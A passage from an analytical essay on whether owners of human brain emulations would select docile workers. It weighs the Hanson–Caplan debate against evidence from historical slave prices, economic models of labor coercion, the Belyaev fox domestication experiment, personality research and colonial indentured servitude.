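The illustration supports this if the independent worker does as well for herself as she would for an owner. Suppose she owns herself and, like Ada, wants 5 a month beyond her running costs. She needs no guards, so a client can buy her output of 130 for 105 and keep 25. The docile slave would have to produce 127 for her owner to keep as much. But the independent worker's owner could also keep 25 without freeing her, by spending 5 on her comfort rather than 20 on keeping her afraid. He would then want a worker he can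 please for little money.

Owners might also gain little by enslaving anyone. A reader commenting on *The Future of Slavery* pointed out that when free emulations earn barely more than it costs to run them, an owner can take almost nothing. If they earn 0.1 percent more than subsistence, monitoring that costs 0.1 percent uses up the whole gain, and even a slight preference for free labor among customers would make slavery unprofitable. Ada earns 5 a month above running costs, which would pay for little monitoring.

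But this applies only once copying has brought wages down. While contract lawyers still earn 200 a month, anyone who seizes one gains 100 a month from each copy. The temptation to enslave emulations would be greatest at the beginning, when few exist and the law on them is unsettled. An owner can also keep making copies after a clan would have stopped to keep its wages high.

Matt Cederholm, another of Caplan's readers, asked why owners wouldn't copy people who enjoy servitude. If such a person exists and is good at the job, she is both docile and self-motivated. An owner might do almost as well with someone who loves the work but dislikes taking orders. A lawyer who would happily draft contracts all day might produce 130 and cost 2, for a profit of 28, the highest in the comparison.

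A worker who is self-motivated but not docile would become a problem only if her owner wanted her to do something else. A firm that needs the same task done for years would probably prefer her, while a firm that moves its staff to new work every week would have more use for an obedient worker. Caplan asks why owners wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" humans, but the people he describes have both traits, so he doesn't address the choice between them.

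Hanson suggested that owners might want docility for its own sake, out of a passion for dominating creatures they don't respect, even if it somewhat reduced output. Caplan rejected this as unnecessary, since he thinks docility is profitable. If it isn't, owners in a competitive market who insist on it would have to keep accepting lower profits than those who don't.

### Five random pages

Hanson asked Caplan to rate the accuracy of *The Age of Em* against what tenured social scientists would have produced if given the same task. Caplan (2016) put it at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts. He argued that the analysis depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory covers this. If owners copied the most robot-like people and treated them as slaves, he said, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong. In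 another post, Caplan (2016) called it silly to discuss the love lives and religion of emulations.

Hanson didn't think docility mattered that much to most of his book, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, then quoted the text in short passages and judged each one.

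Caplan agreed that copying whole teams would help productive firms displace unproductive ones. Hanson describes clans that supply workers to large labor markets, but Caplan saw no reason for robot-like emulations to form clans, since they would belong to their owners' teams. Hanson also wonders whether workers who never fall physically ill might claim mental illness to get out of things, and Caplan answered that robot-like emulations won't make excuses. Caplan expected humans to hold all wealth, rather than the shrinking share Hanson expects, because emulations would own nothing. He said he was now more inclined to call Hanson "only 80% wrong", though he wasn't sure how to score the exercise.

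Hanson redid the count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, using the 23 passages Caplan had quoted. He set four aside because Caplan said he couldn't judge one, disputed a single word in another and, in Hanson's view, misread the other two. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected 12, which made Hanson 63 percent wrong by Caplan's judgments. Six of the rejections depended on emulations being robot-like, and without those six the figure fell to 31 percent.

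Most of the gap between 80 and 63 percent comes from how vague passages are counted. Caplan called three of the seven passages he accepted very vague but OK. Without those three, he rejects 12 of 16, or 75 percent. With only 19 passages from five pages, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The count also measures only how often Caplan disagrees with Hanson, who may be right in some of those cases.

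Eight of Caplan's 12 rejections rest on his picture of emulations as owned, robot-like workers. These are the six that Hanson identified, one about who holds the wealth, and one in which Caplan expects rich humans to want more varied products. Without these eight, he rejects only four of 19 passages, or 21 percent, and most of those concern where emulations would live and how they would innovate. At least on these pages, Caplan was right that a great deal depends on who gets emulated, and Hanson was right that the two agree on much of the rest.

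Hanson says he and Caplan also agree that competition would seek out the most productive combination of people, mental tweaks, training and organization. They disagree about where to find evidence of it. Hanson looks to the most productive people now alive, who he says are not remotely robot-like, and to dozens of studies of what correlates with productivity. Caplan thinks such evidence is misleading because those people can quit. Hanson asked him to name any workers or groups who fit Caplan's description and to cite supporting research.

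That request seems reasonable, though nobody has studied highly talented people who could not quit and whose owners could copy them. Hanson allowed on Overcoming Bias that emulations might be somewhat more submissive than workers today. He noted that employees in rich countries already accept far more open dominance and ranking at work than most foragers or farmers would have. There is a lot of room between the two positions, since emulations could take orders more readily than any present employee and still fall in love.

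### Changing the template

The owner can also alter a template instead of taking people as he finds them. If the docile worker in the illustration accepts a change to her mind that raises her output by 10 percent, to 126.5, her owner's profit rises from 13 to 24.5. That is more than he would earn from even the independent worker with valuable initiative, provided that he can't improve that worker in the same way.

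An owner can probably edit an emulated worker, since he doesn't need her consent. A reader of Hanson's post noted that such edits are much easier to test on software than on animals, because the experimenter can see what a change does, reverse it and try again.

An owner still benefits from a willing subject, because many side effects first appear in the subject's own reports of mood, attention or memory. A copy that wants the experiments to stop has good reason to lie in those reports. A docile copy is more likely to tell the truth, though it may also say what it thinks the owner wants to hear.

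Editing also weakens the case for choosing docile people. Suppose an edit makes the independent worker, whose initiative brings her output to 140, as cheap to control as the docile one. If her output doesn't change, her owner's profit rises from 20 to 38, so the edit is worth making as long as it reduces her output by less than 18. The choice between the two templates depended on the same figure, but now the owner is weighing the initiative and resistance of a single worker. He would look for the most talented person available and edit out whatever made her hard to control.

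Whether this would work depends on how separate the two traits are, and on whether engineers can make more than the small tweaks Hanson expects. A readiness to object may be as useful as the wandering mind he defended against Alexander. A lawyer who tells her owner that his instructions are stupid may be using the same judgment she uses to find a flaw in a contract.

Owners who had no useful way to edit emulations could still train one as a template. The reader who pointed out the thin margins on slave labor suggested that an owner could get around them by raising one emulation in an extremely punishing environment, copying it, and merely pretending that he would punish the copies. Slave breakers had to work on each rebellious slave separately, but the owner would need to break only the template. If that costs 1,000,000, the cost per copy is 10 for 100,000 copies and 1 for a million.

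This makes both fear and docility easy to instill, so it doesn't favor naturally docile people either. Fear may also make the worker less useful, because a mind that has learned never to risk punishment will probably avoid guessing, reporting bad news and suggesting unusual ideas, and so will all its copies.

Finding a change that works would be very profitable. A reader of Hanson's answer to Alexander on Overcoming Bias imagined researchers who modify one emulation to do the same work with 10 percent less processing power. Its copies could take over an industry, and if they paid 5 percent of their wages in license fees, the researchers would collect 5 percent of the industry's wages until somebody did better. In the illustration, the same saving would raise the profit on a docile worker from 13 to 23.

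If editing became that good, owners would care less about how obedient a person was before the scan and more about how well her mind worked after editing. They would value a stubborn genius who could still think clearly after fifty edits more than an obedient clerk who could no longer function after two.

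## What slave owners paid for

Slave owners in the American South could not edit minds or copy their best workers, so they had to buy the traits they wanted one person at a time. Thousands of their receipts survive. If owners value docility more than skill and initiative, as Caplan expects the owners of emulations to do, the prices slave owners paid should show some sign of it.

### Skill, age and running away

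In *The Structure of Slave Prices in New Orleans, 1804 to 1862*, Kotlikoff (1979) used invoices for more than 5,700 slaves sold in the city to estimate how price varied with a slave's characteristics and the terms of the sale. Age mattered a great deal in slave markets because buyers were paying for the years of work a person had left. In a survey of research on American slavery, the economist Bourne reports that New Orleans prices peaked at about age 22 for women and 25 for men. In the older slave states, a boy of 14 sold for 71 percent of the price of a man of 27.

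Skilled workers sold for 40 to 55 percent more than others. According to an article on Econlib, a blacksmith sold for 55 percent more than a prime field hand, and a disabled or unreliable slave for up to 65 percent less. A Civil War forum member, archieclement, quotes a more detailed list from an essay he doesn't name. The list is secondhand but consistent with the other figures.

| Characteristic | Change in price |
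|---|---|
| Blacksmith | +55% |
| Carpenter | +45% |
| Cook | +20% |
| Other domestic skills | +15% |
| Physical impairment | −30% |
| Drinking or a similar vice | −50% |
| Crippled | −60% |
| Known runaway | −60% |

Bourne gives $1,300 to $1,500 as the price of a prime field hand in 1850. By this list, a man worth $1,400 would have sold for $2,170 as a blacksmith and $560 as a known runaway. If the two adjustments multiply, a blacksmith known to run away would have sold for $868, much less than the $1,400 for an unskilled man who stayed.

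Skill also counted for less among slaves than among free workers. Ruef (2012), in *Constructing Labor Markets*, compared 75,099 sales, appraisals and hires of slaves between 1831 and 1865 with 1,378 labor contracts that former slaves signed after emancipation. Occupational skill influenced free wages more than it influenced slave sale prices, appraisals or hiring rates. One slave trader's price table from the early 1850s put an eight-year-old boy at $300 and a twenty-year-old field hand at $900, and did not list skills. An army quartermaster in wartime Washington reported that free Black farm laborers earned $10 to $15 a month, while a small group of blacksmiths, wheelwrights and other artisans earned $35 to $60.

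Government wages in wartime are not strictly comparable with slave prices, but the difference is large. Ruef's explanation is that buyers had trouble checking whether slaves had the skills sellers claimed, and that many skills were useful only on one plantation. The buyer of an emulated contract lawyer would have neither problem, because they could test a copy on some contracts before paying.

### How close the records come to docility

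A history of running away is the closest thing in these records to a measure of docility, but it is a poor one. It identifies only people who resisted in one dangerous way, so it does not distinguish a willing servant from someone who hated her owner but would not leave her children. Running away also takes planning and initiative, so the discount on runaways may partly reflect traits that an owner would have liked in a bookkeeper. Buyers may also have avoided runaways only because they feared losing a large investment.

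Bourne lists temperament among the things that affected price, but her examples of troublesome slaves are runaways, thieves, layabouts, drunks and slow learners, which mixes disobedience with drinking and lack of ability. When Hanson wrote *The Future of Slavery*, he looked for data on how docility affected prices and found none, and no later study seems to have measured the effect directly. But he found that buyers paid more when a seller guaranteed that a slave was healthy and would not run away. Louisiana law also let a buyer cancel the purchase if the slave turned out to be a habitual runaway.

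The premium for artisans may partly reflect good behavior. Ruef notes that many masters gave slaves specialized titles and training as a reward for talent or loyalty. A buyer who paid extra for a carpenter was therefore also paying for someone a previous owner had trusted with tools.

Another reason for caution is that owners did not bear the full cost of controlling unwilling workers. Southern counties organized citizen patrols to catch fugitives. Bourne estimates that perhaps 15,000 slaves escaped in the decade before the Civil War, or about one in 2,500 a year out of close to four million, though many more must have tried. An owner who had to pay for his own patrols might have valued docility more.

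Hansen corrected several points in Hanson's quick survey, including the share of slaves in the Southern population, which Bourne puts at 32 percent overall in 1860 and under 2 percent in Delaware. Hansen also pointed out that historians do not regard indentured servitude as a form of slavery. Southern credit markets were well developed and financed many slave purchases, so a shortage of credit is a poor explanation for why owners seldom turned slaves into debtors. Finally, nobody knows how many slave children had white fathers, though as many as 10 percent of former slaves questioned by Black interviewers said their father was white.

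Slave buyers paid for more than work. Light-skinned women, whom owners often used as concubines, sold for 5 percent more in New Orleans, and women likely to bear children also sold for more.

### Whether breaking worked

Caplan cited slave breakers as evidence that docility was profitable, but gives no figures on how common they were or how often they succeeded. In the best-known case, Frederick Douglass's master hired him out for a year to a Maryland farmer with a reputation for breaking slaves. The farmer whipped Douglass regularly for six months, but stopped after Douglass fought back. Four years later, Douglass escaped to the North. His case may not be typical, because a man whom a breaker had broken was less likely to become famous.

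The discount on runaways is better evidence. It was $840 on a field hand worth $1,400. If a breaker could reliably have stopped a slave from running away for $200, dealers would have bought runaways, had them broken and resold them at a profit until the discount fell to about $200. It stayed well above that, so buyers presumably doubted that anyone could do this, or doubted the dealer who said he had. Breaking may also have already failed on some known runaways.

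An owner of emulations can use a much less reliable method of breaking workers than a slave owner could. If the method works on one copy in a hundred, he can save that copy as his template and delete the other ninety-nine.

### Fear and careful work

Owners used different methods on different slaves. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, explained the pattern by separating work that mainly needs effort, such as digging a ditch, from work that mainly needs care, such as pruning a vine. An overseer can see at a glance who is slacking at digging, but the damage from a bad pruning cut may not appear until the next harvest.

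In Fenoaltea's model, pain and close supervision make people work harder, so owners profit from using them for heavy labor such as digging ditches. But fear and anger also cause high arousal, which helps with physical exertion and interferes with thought. He cites a claim that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. Historians have disputed that figure, but fear plausibly impairs careful work such as surgery. Workers whose owners hurt them also have a reason to do damage. For careful work, therefore, owners do better with ordinary rewards, and sometimes with the promise of freedom.

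Cotton suited the harsher method because gangs of field hands did synchronized tasks while an overseer watched, and they could ruin little. Fenoaltea estimates that an American slave worked with about $200 of property that carelessness or malice could damage, a quarter of the average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, planting alone cost about as much per slave as the slave did, even allowing for four dependents per worker.

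A slave carpenter in a Southern city could live very differently from a plantation slave. Ruef describes hired slaves who chose their own employers, negotiated their conditions and kept part of their earnings. Some saved enough to buy their freedom, which ordinary plantation slaves could hardly hope to do. Fenoaltea found the same division between skilled and unskilled workers in mining. At Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, the men who carried and ground the ore were unfree, while the skilled pickmen at the seam were free. In the Colombian Chocó, owners freed many of their slave miners, who separated gold from river gravel, a task that takes more care than strength.

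Owners also rewarded field hands, with Sundays off, cash bonuses and plots of their own. Generosity to artisans was not always profitable. John McDonogh, a New Orleans builder, let his slaves buy their freedom, and he set the price for one man at $600 after turning down $5,000 for him. McDonogh is a favorite example of profitable manumission, but Fenoaltea concluded that the $600 price looked more like philanthropy.

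Caplan attributes the better treatment of artisans to their owners' ignorance of how much artisans could produce. The same history also fits the view that fear spoils careful work, but the two explanations lead to opposite predictions about emulations. If ignorance was the obstacle, owners can use trial copies to learn what an emulated lawyer can produce, then threaten her as planters threatened field hands. If fear itself spoils careful work, threats will make her work worse even when her owner knows exactly what she can do when calm. An owner could settle the question in an afternoon by giving the same contract to a hundred frightened copies and a hundred calm ones and comparing their work.

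Fenoaltea's model is a problem for owners who rely on fear, but not necessarily for owners who want docility. A worker who obeys readily without being afraid could prune a vine well. For careful work, an owner needs someone who will do the job properly without threats, whether out of obedience, love of the work or hope of a reward.

### A worker with nowhere to go

A slave's alternatives also affected how owners treated her. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2009), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can both pay and punish. He offers a worker a reward if a project succeeds and a punishment if it fails. If she rejects the offer, she gets

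u − g

where u is the value of her best alternative, such as a job in a city, and g is the harm the employer can do to her before she gets away. They call g "guns", but it also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. If she accepts, her effort, a, is the probability that the project succeeds.

A threat that makes refusal worse by 10 lets the employer cut the reward for success by 10. He pays that reward only when the project succeeds. If the worker succeeds nine times in ten, the threat saves him 9 on average, and if she succeeds three times in ten it saves him only 3. He therefore adds guns until

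marginal cost of guns = a

and an employer who wants more effort also uses more coercion.

The worse a worker's alternative, the smaller the reward she will accept for success, so her employer demands more effort and coerces her more. Coercion also increases when the product sells for more or the employer is more productive. A coerced worker is therefore worse off with a more productive employer, whereas a worker in an ordinary labor market is usually better off with one.

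The model fits the evidence that slaves worked very hard. Bourne cites a much-disputed estimate by the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman that slave farms in the newer cotton states got 53 percent more output than free farms from the same land, labor and equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that coercion raises effort but call it inefficient, because the employer spends resources to take something from the worker, who loses more than the employer gains.

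For an owned emulation, u could be extremely low. The model allows for runaways who end up with another coercive employer:

u = v − G × p / (1 − p)

Here v is what she would get in free work, G is the average level of coercion, and p is the chance that a runaway ends up with another such employer. If p is 0.5, the value of her alternative falls by G. If p is 0.9, it falls by 9G, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches one. For a copy who can run only on slave owners' computers, p is close to one, so the model predicts that her owner will use a lot of coercion and get a lot of effort.

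All workers in the model are identical, so it does not predict which people owners would choose to copy. It suggests that owners with complete power have less need for natural docility in simple work, because even an independent person can be made to obey if she has no way out. Owners would have more use for people with a strong wish to stay alive, whom Hanson expected to do well under self-ownership, because they would be the easiest to threaten. An emulation who sees her own deletion as like forgetting a party can accept it rather than obey, unless her owner is able and willing to keep her running in pain.

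Acemoglu and Wolitzky add another reason why coercion is rare in skilled work. A coerced worker gains nothing from becoming more useful to her employer, who will only demand more, so she neglects the skills he wants and learns the ones that would help her leave. This matters less if a lawyer learned her trade as a free woman before she was scanned. But it still applies to anything her copies might learn afterward, so an owner who needs them to keep up with changes in the law would have to motivate them by something other than coercion.

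An abundance of copies could encourage or discourage coercion. More workers make products cheaper, which reduces the value of each worker's effort and so the gain from coercion. But more workers also lower wages in free work, which encourages coercion by worsening slaves' alternatives. An employer who must invest in guards before knowing how many workers he will have is also more willing to do so when workers are plentiful. The model does not determine which effect would be larger among emulations.

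### What copying changes

Most slaves were captives or the children of slaves, and owners took them more or less as they came. The prices therefore show how buyers valued differences among ordinary people, most of them field hands, but not what a buyer would have done if he could have searched a million people for one template.

The ability to copy workers matters most for the troublesome ones. Runaway slaves sold for 60 percent less, but people still bought them, so they stayed in the workforce. If copies of one emulated worker can fill a whole trade, a preference for docility that only lowered a troublesome slave's price could exclude such workers altogether. A preference for skill could exclude less skilled workers in the same way. Owners would look for someone both docile and skilled, and slave prices give little idea of how often those traits occur together.

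The size of the discounts does not carry over to emulations either. A planter whose slave escaped lost everything he had paid for her. An emulation's owner who loses one copy still has the template, but whoever shelters the fugitive can copy her and may soon be selling the same skills for less. The escape could cost the owner less than it cost the planter, or it could ruin him, depending on whether the law lets anyone else run her.

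Fenoaltea's argument about fear carries over better, because it concerns how human minds work under threat, and an emulation has a human mind. But an emulation's work would be more like the carpenter's than the field hand's, because it requires care. A contract lawyer, for example, can do her client great harm with one careless clause.

Slavery provides no evidence about what happens when owners select for docility over many generations. Southern planters wanted their slaves to have large families because they hoped to gain more slaves, regardless of temperament. Their letters discuss fertile women as a form of capital, but Bourne reports that researchers have found little evidence of deliberate breeding.

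## What else changes when docility is selected: foxes and personality research

Caplan compared owned emulations with farm animals bred for docility to explain why the emulations would not rebel, but he did not ask what else such breeding changes. An owner who chooses a template for its obedience also gets whatever traits tend to come with obedience, and some of them could reduce output by more than he saves on coercion.

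### Breeding foxes for tameness

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Many domestic animals have floppy ears, patchy coats or curly tails, which their wild relatives lack. Belyaev suspected that people had produced these features by accident by choosing animals that tolerated them. He tested the idea on silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox that farmers raised for fur. Trut (1999), who led the work after Belyaev's death, describes the procedure in *Early Canid Domestication*.

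The team started with 30 males and 100 females. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. Staff then put each fox in one of three classes. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation, the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters.

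Selection was strict, with only 4 or 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females becoming parents in the years before Trut wrote. Nobody trained the foxes, and most lived in cages with little human contact, so that any change in the population would be inherited. The elite made up 18 percent of pups in the tenth generation and 35 percent in the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations, they were 70 to 80 percent of the population.

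The foxes' bodies changed too. After 12 generations, their resting levels of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones, were slightly more than half those of a control group. By generations 28 to 30, the level had halved again. Tame pups first showed fear of unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later, while other foxes showed it at six weeks, so the tame pups had longer to get used to people. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails, and later by shorter legs and misaligned jaws.

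Tameness is not quite the docility that Caplan's owners would want. The foxes that most resembled a docile worker were in Class II, which tolerated handling without seeming to enjoy it. Belyaev's team went on to breed foxes that sought out human company. The foxes did no work, so the experiment can't show whether tameness makes an animal better or worse at a job. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, does report that the tame foxes have one useful ability that wild foxes lack. They can follow a human's gaze as well as dogs can.

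The hormone results suggest that an owner may have trouble getting workers who are both docile and afraid of him. Trut found that the tame foxes' adrenal glands also reacted less sharply to emotional stress. If calm, obedient people are similar, threats would affect them less, though the owner would also need threats less.

### What a second line of foxes showed

Belyaev's team also bred a separate line of foxes for aggression. According to Popular Science's *The genes that turn wild animals into pets*, these foxes growled at and attacked anyone who came near. They serve as a check on the tame line, because a change that appears in both lines can't be a result of tameness.

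Biologists have often claimed that domestication shrinks the brain, which would be a concern for anyone selecting docile workers for skilled jobs. *Neuromorphological Changes following Selection for Tameness and Aggression* (2021) compared the brains of 30 male foxes and found no such reduction in the tame line. Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more gray matter than ordinary farm foxes, so the increase was not specific to tameness.

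Experiments on the red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, are more relevant to an employer. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, describes junglefowl that researchers bred for low fear of humans. The birds became calmer, more tolerant of one another and less inclined to explore, but they were as keen as ever to perch and bathe in dust.

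The loss of curiosity is the most worrying of these findings for an owner who needs workers with initiative. But the dust bathing counts against Caplan's prediction that most emulations would have "little human personality". Even strong selection for calmness left the rest of the birds' character largely unchanged, so a docile emulation might still want to make friends, gossip and garden.

### How much really came with tameness

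Many domestic animals share a set of features that biologists call the domestication syndrome. If selecting for tameness produces the whole set, docility is hard to get on its own. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, argued that the fox experiment does not show that selecting for tameness has this effect.

Their main objection is that the foxes descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had been breeding since the 1880s. A promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Photographs from 1922 show Canadian farm foxes eating near a man and sitting in his arms. The island's breeders had also deliberately selected for white markings, and some of their adult foxes had a floppy ear. Belyaev and Trut never hid that they began with farm foxes, but popular accounts often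 left it out, and Dugatkin still described the founders as effectively a wild population.

Lord and colleagues also collected figures for how common the new features were.

| Feature | Tame line | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

White patches and curled tails were clearly more common in the tame line, but most tame foxes had neither. Chance could explain even large differences, because both populations descended from few animals. To show that a feature comes with tameness, researchers would also need to find it more often in the tamest animals within the line. Lord and colleagues found no such data for any feature in the table.

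Trut had considered a related explanation, that inbreeding had exposed hidden mutations, but rejected it because the team had brought in foxes from other farms and kept inbreeding low. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a reply to Lord and colleagues, accepted some of their points about the foxes' origins but called their criteria too restrictive because the criteria exclude features found in almost all domestic animals. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the only trait domestic animals clearly share is tameness, which is part of what "domesticated" means.

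Researchers still disagree about the domestication syndrome. Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons*, found shorter snouts in city raccoons, as the syndrome predicts, though cities differ from the countryside in many ways besides the number of people. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts that the syndrome exists but rejects tameness as the cause.

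Genetic research has confirmed that the tame foxes' behavior is partly inherited, but has not found one gene that controls it. In 2018, the NZ Herald reported that researchers had identified 103 stretches of the fox genome that breeding seemed to have changed. The tame foxes had a version of SorCS1, a gene that affects connections between brain cells, which the aggressive foxes lacked. The researchers expected another region to have changed in the tame foxes, but it had changed in the aggressive ones, according to Discover's *Who's A Good Fox?* More recently, *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* linked tameness to some of the same stretches of DNA as the brain differences that came with domestication.

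Much of this dispute matters less for emulations. The most popular explanation of the syndrome is that selection for tameness alters neural crest cells, which move through the early embryo and help to form the adrenal glands, the face and the pigment in the coat. But an emulation's owner copies an adult brain instead of growing one from an embryo, so he needs to know only which traits go together among adults.

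### Docile people at work

Psychologists usually describe personality by five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a tendency toward worry, anger and low mood. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reports that this framework groups docility with submissiveness, dependence and pliancy as "passivity". He says passivity is most strongly associated with high neuroticism, and also with high agreeableness and low openness. Neurotic people tend to be less productive, which would put a docile worker at a disadvantage from the start.

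Hanson cites no study for this, and passivity is a poor match for docility in the sense of readiness to obey. A dependent, anxious clerk may need constant reassurance, while a calm one may do as she is told. *Between Facets and Domains* (DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson, 2007) divides each of the Big Five personality traits into two narrower ones. It splits agreeableness into compassion and politeness, extraversion into enthusiasm and assertiveness, and conscientiousness into orderliness and industriousness. High politeness and low assertiveness seem closer to docility than worry does, but Hanson's list leaves out extraversion. Of the ten narrower traits, industriousness is the closest to self-motivation.

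Some of the little direct evidence on obedience comes from a fake television game show in which contestants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. Bègue and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, telephoned 66 of the contestants eight months later and measured their personalities. Contestants willing to give stronger shocks tended to be more agreeable and conscientious. The sample is small, and an evening in a television studio is very different from a working life. Still, the result suggests that some people obey because they are considerate and dutiful, traits that employers generally like.

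Zell and Lesick (2022), in *Big Five Personality Traits and Performance*, combined 54 meta-analyses. They found that job performance had a correlation of 0.20 with conscientiousness and −0.15 with neuroticism. Agreeableness had a correlation of 0.10 with overall performance, which includes schoolwork. These correlations are weak. Someone two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, roughly the top 2 percent, would be expected to perform only 0.4 standard deviations above average at work.

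Docility could therefore come with slightly better or slightly worse work, depending on why the person is docile. An owner would do better with someone who obeys out of duty than with one who obeys out of anxiety. But supervisors' ratings are a common measure of job performance, and supervisors may give high marks to people who don't argue with them.

The evidence for self-motivation is stronger. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) pooled 183 samples of people at school, at work and in physical activities. Intrinsic motivation, which means doing something out of enjoyment or interest, correlated with performance at between 0.21 and 0.45. When analyzed together with incentives such as pay, intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of work, and incentives better predicted its quantity.

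This is close to the distinction Fenoaltea drew between careful work and heavy labor. An owner who wants as many routine contracts as possible could rely mainly on rewards, but one who wants contracts without mistakes would have more use for a lawyer who likes drafting. Some of the correlation probably arises because people tend to enjoy what they are good at. That is a problem for an employer who hopes to raise output by making workers enjoy their jobs. It is much less of a problem for one choosing a template, because someone who enjoys the work is likely to be good at it, whether the enjoyment or the skill came first.

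### Breeding an average and copying an exception

Fox breeders had to move a whole population, and they lost most of each gain along the way. Geneticists estimate the change from one generation to the next as

R = h² × S

where S is how far the chosen parents are above the population's average, h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and R is how far the next generation moves. Trut's team estimated that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how foxes reacted to an experimenter. If tameness follows a bell curve, parents chosen as strictly as hers would be about 1.7 standard deviations above average. Their pups would then be only about 0.6 above it.

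A copy keeps all of its template's advantage, which is about 3.85 standard deviations for the best of 10,000 candidates. Breeders gaining 0.6 standard deviations per generation would need between six and seven generations to move the average that far, even if progress never slowed.

Copying does not remove the risk of unwanted side effects if the owner selects only for docility. Suppose that docility and skill at drafting contracts have a correlation of −0.3. The most docile person in 10,000 would then, on average, be about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean in skill. But an owner can look for someone who has both traits. The next table shows how rare people in the top 1 percent for each trait would be, assuming that both traits follow bell curves.

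| Correlation between docility and skill | In the top 1% for both | Number among eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| −0.3 | about 1 in 180,000 | about 44,000 |
| −0.5 | about 1 in 6.7 million | about 1,200 |

Nobody has measured this correlation, and the personality research gives little reason to expect one as strong as −0.5. Even at −0.5, more than a thousand such people would exist, and copies of one would be enough to fill the trade. So if docile people tend to be timid or incurious, an owner could still find an exception. A breeder would have to work against the same correlation in every generation.

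An owner would first have to find someone both docile and skilled, though. If all the templates came from a thousand volunteers, the chance that any of them was in the top 1 percent for both traits would be less than one in ten, even if the traits were uncorrelated. Early owners might have to choose between docility and skill just because few people had been scanned. They could search far more widely by testing people before scanning them, but people can pass a test by pretending to be docile, and an owner can't repeat the test on identical copies until he has paid for the scan.

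Copying also makes chance traits matter more. Lord and colleagues warned that chance can shape a fox population with few ancestors, and a workforce copied from one person has only one ancestor. If that person also happens to be gullible, every worker in the trade will be gullible too.

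## The indebted copy: indenture between ownership and freedom

An owner can copy anyone whose scan he holds, but a lender needs someone who will agree to take on the loan. In Hanson's 1994 scenario, a copy can borrow the money for its new brain and body and start life in debt. The loan might come from the original or from an investor, who might share the risk instead of demanding fixed payments.

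Nobody can ask a copy for its consent before it exists, so Hanson proposed in *Shulman On Superorgs* that the original agree to the copy's terms. He compares copies that risk ending when their money runs out to farmers, who have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land. A copy's freedom depends on what the lender gets besides repayment.

### Four ways to divide control

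Hanson distinguishes four ways to divide control over a worker's pain, actions and income in *The Future of Slavery*.

| Package | Who directs the work | Use of pain | Who gets the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Owner, in detail | Frequent threats | Owner |
| Mixed control | Owner, but the worker decides many details | Rare | Owner, but the worker may keep what is left over |
| Debt | Worker | Only in rare situations | Worker, after paying the lender |
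| Ransom | Worker and her associates | Depends on the new terms | Worker and her associates, often after paying a new lender |

Galley rowers worked under full control. Mixed control was more common for domestic slaves. Hanson points out that free people often sell the same package of rights for short periods when they take ordinary jobs. The main difference is how easily they can change jobs. His debt package includes sharecropping, and he compares it to the way many slaves in Southern cities paid their owners a fixed sum, a percentage of their earnings, or both. A ransomed worker often ends up in debt as well, owing someone who is better able to motivate and monitor her.

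Indenture can fall under more than one of these packages. A colonial servant had to do the work her master chose, so she was under something like mixed control, but only for a few years. An emulation who repays a loan from any job she likes is simply in debt. In *Coercion/Consent in Labour*, Steinfeld (2009) reviewed American court cases on involuntary servitude and concluded that the pressures on workers run along a continuum from severe to mild. The same contract can also become harsher if wages fall.

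Hanson favors debt over full control for most emulated jobs. But he also reports that about 0.3 percent of the world's people are in slavery today, mostly in debt bondage, so debt can evidently give a lender a great deal of control.

### Servants who sold a few years

Many English emigrants to colonial America were in much the same position as a copy without hardware. They could earn a living once they arrived, but could not pay for the voyage. *The Market Evaluation of Human Capital* (Galenson 1981) describes how they borrowed the fare. A servant signed a contract, called an indenture, with a merchant in England. The merchant shipped her across the Atlantic, which usually cost £5 or £6, and sold the contract to a planter. The planter fed and housed her for the term and gave her a payment called freedom dues at the end. He could also sell the rest of her term to someone else. Galenson notes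 elsewhere that over half of the Europeans who came to the colonies between the 1640s and the Revolution were indentured servants.

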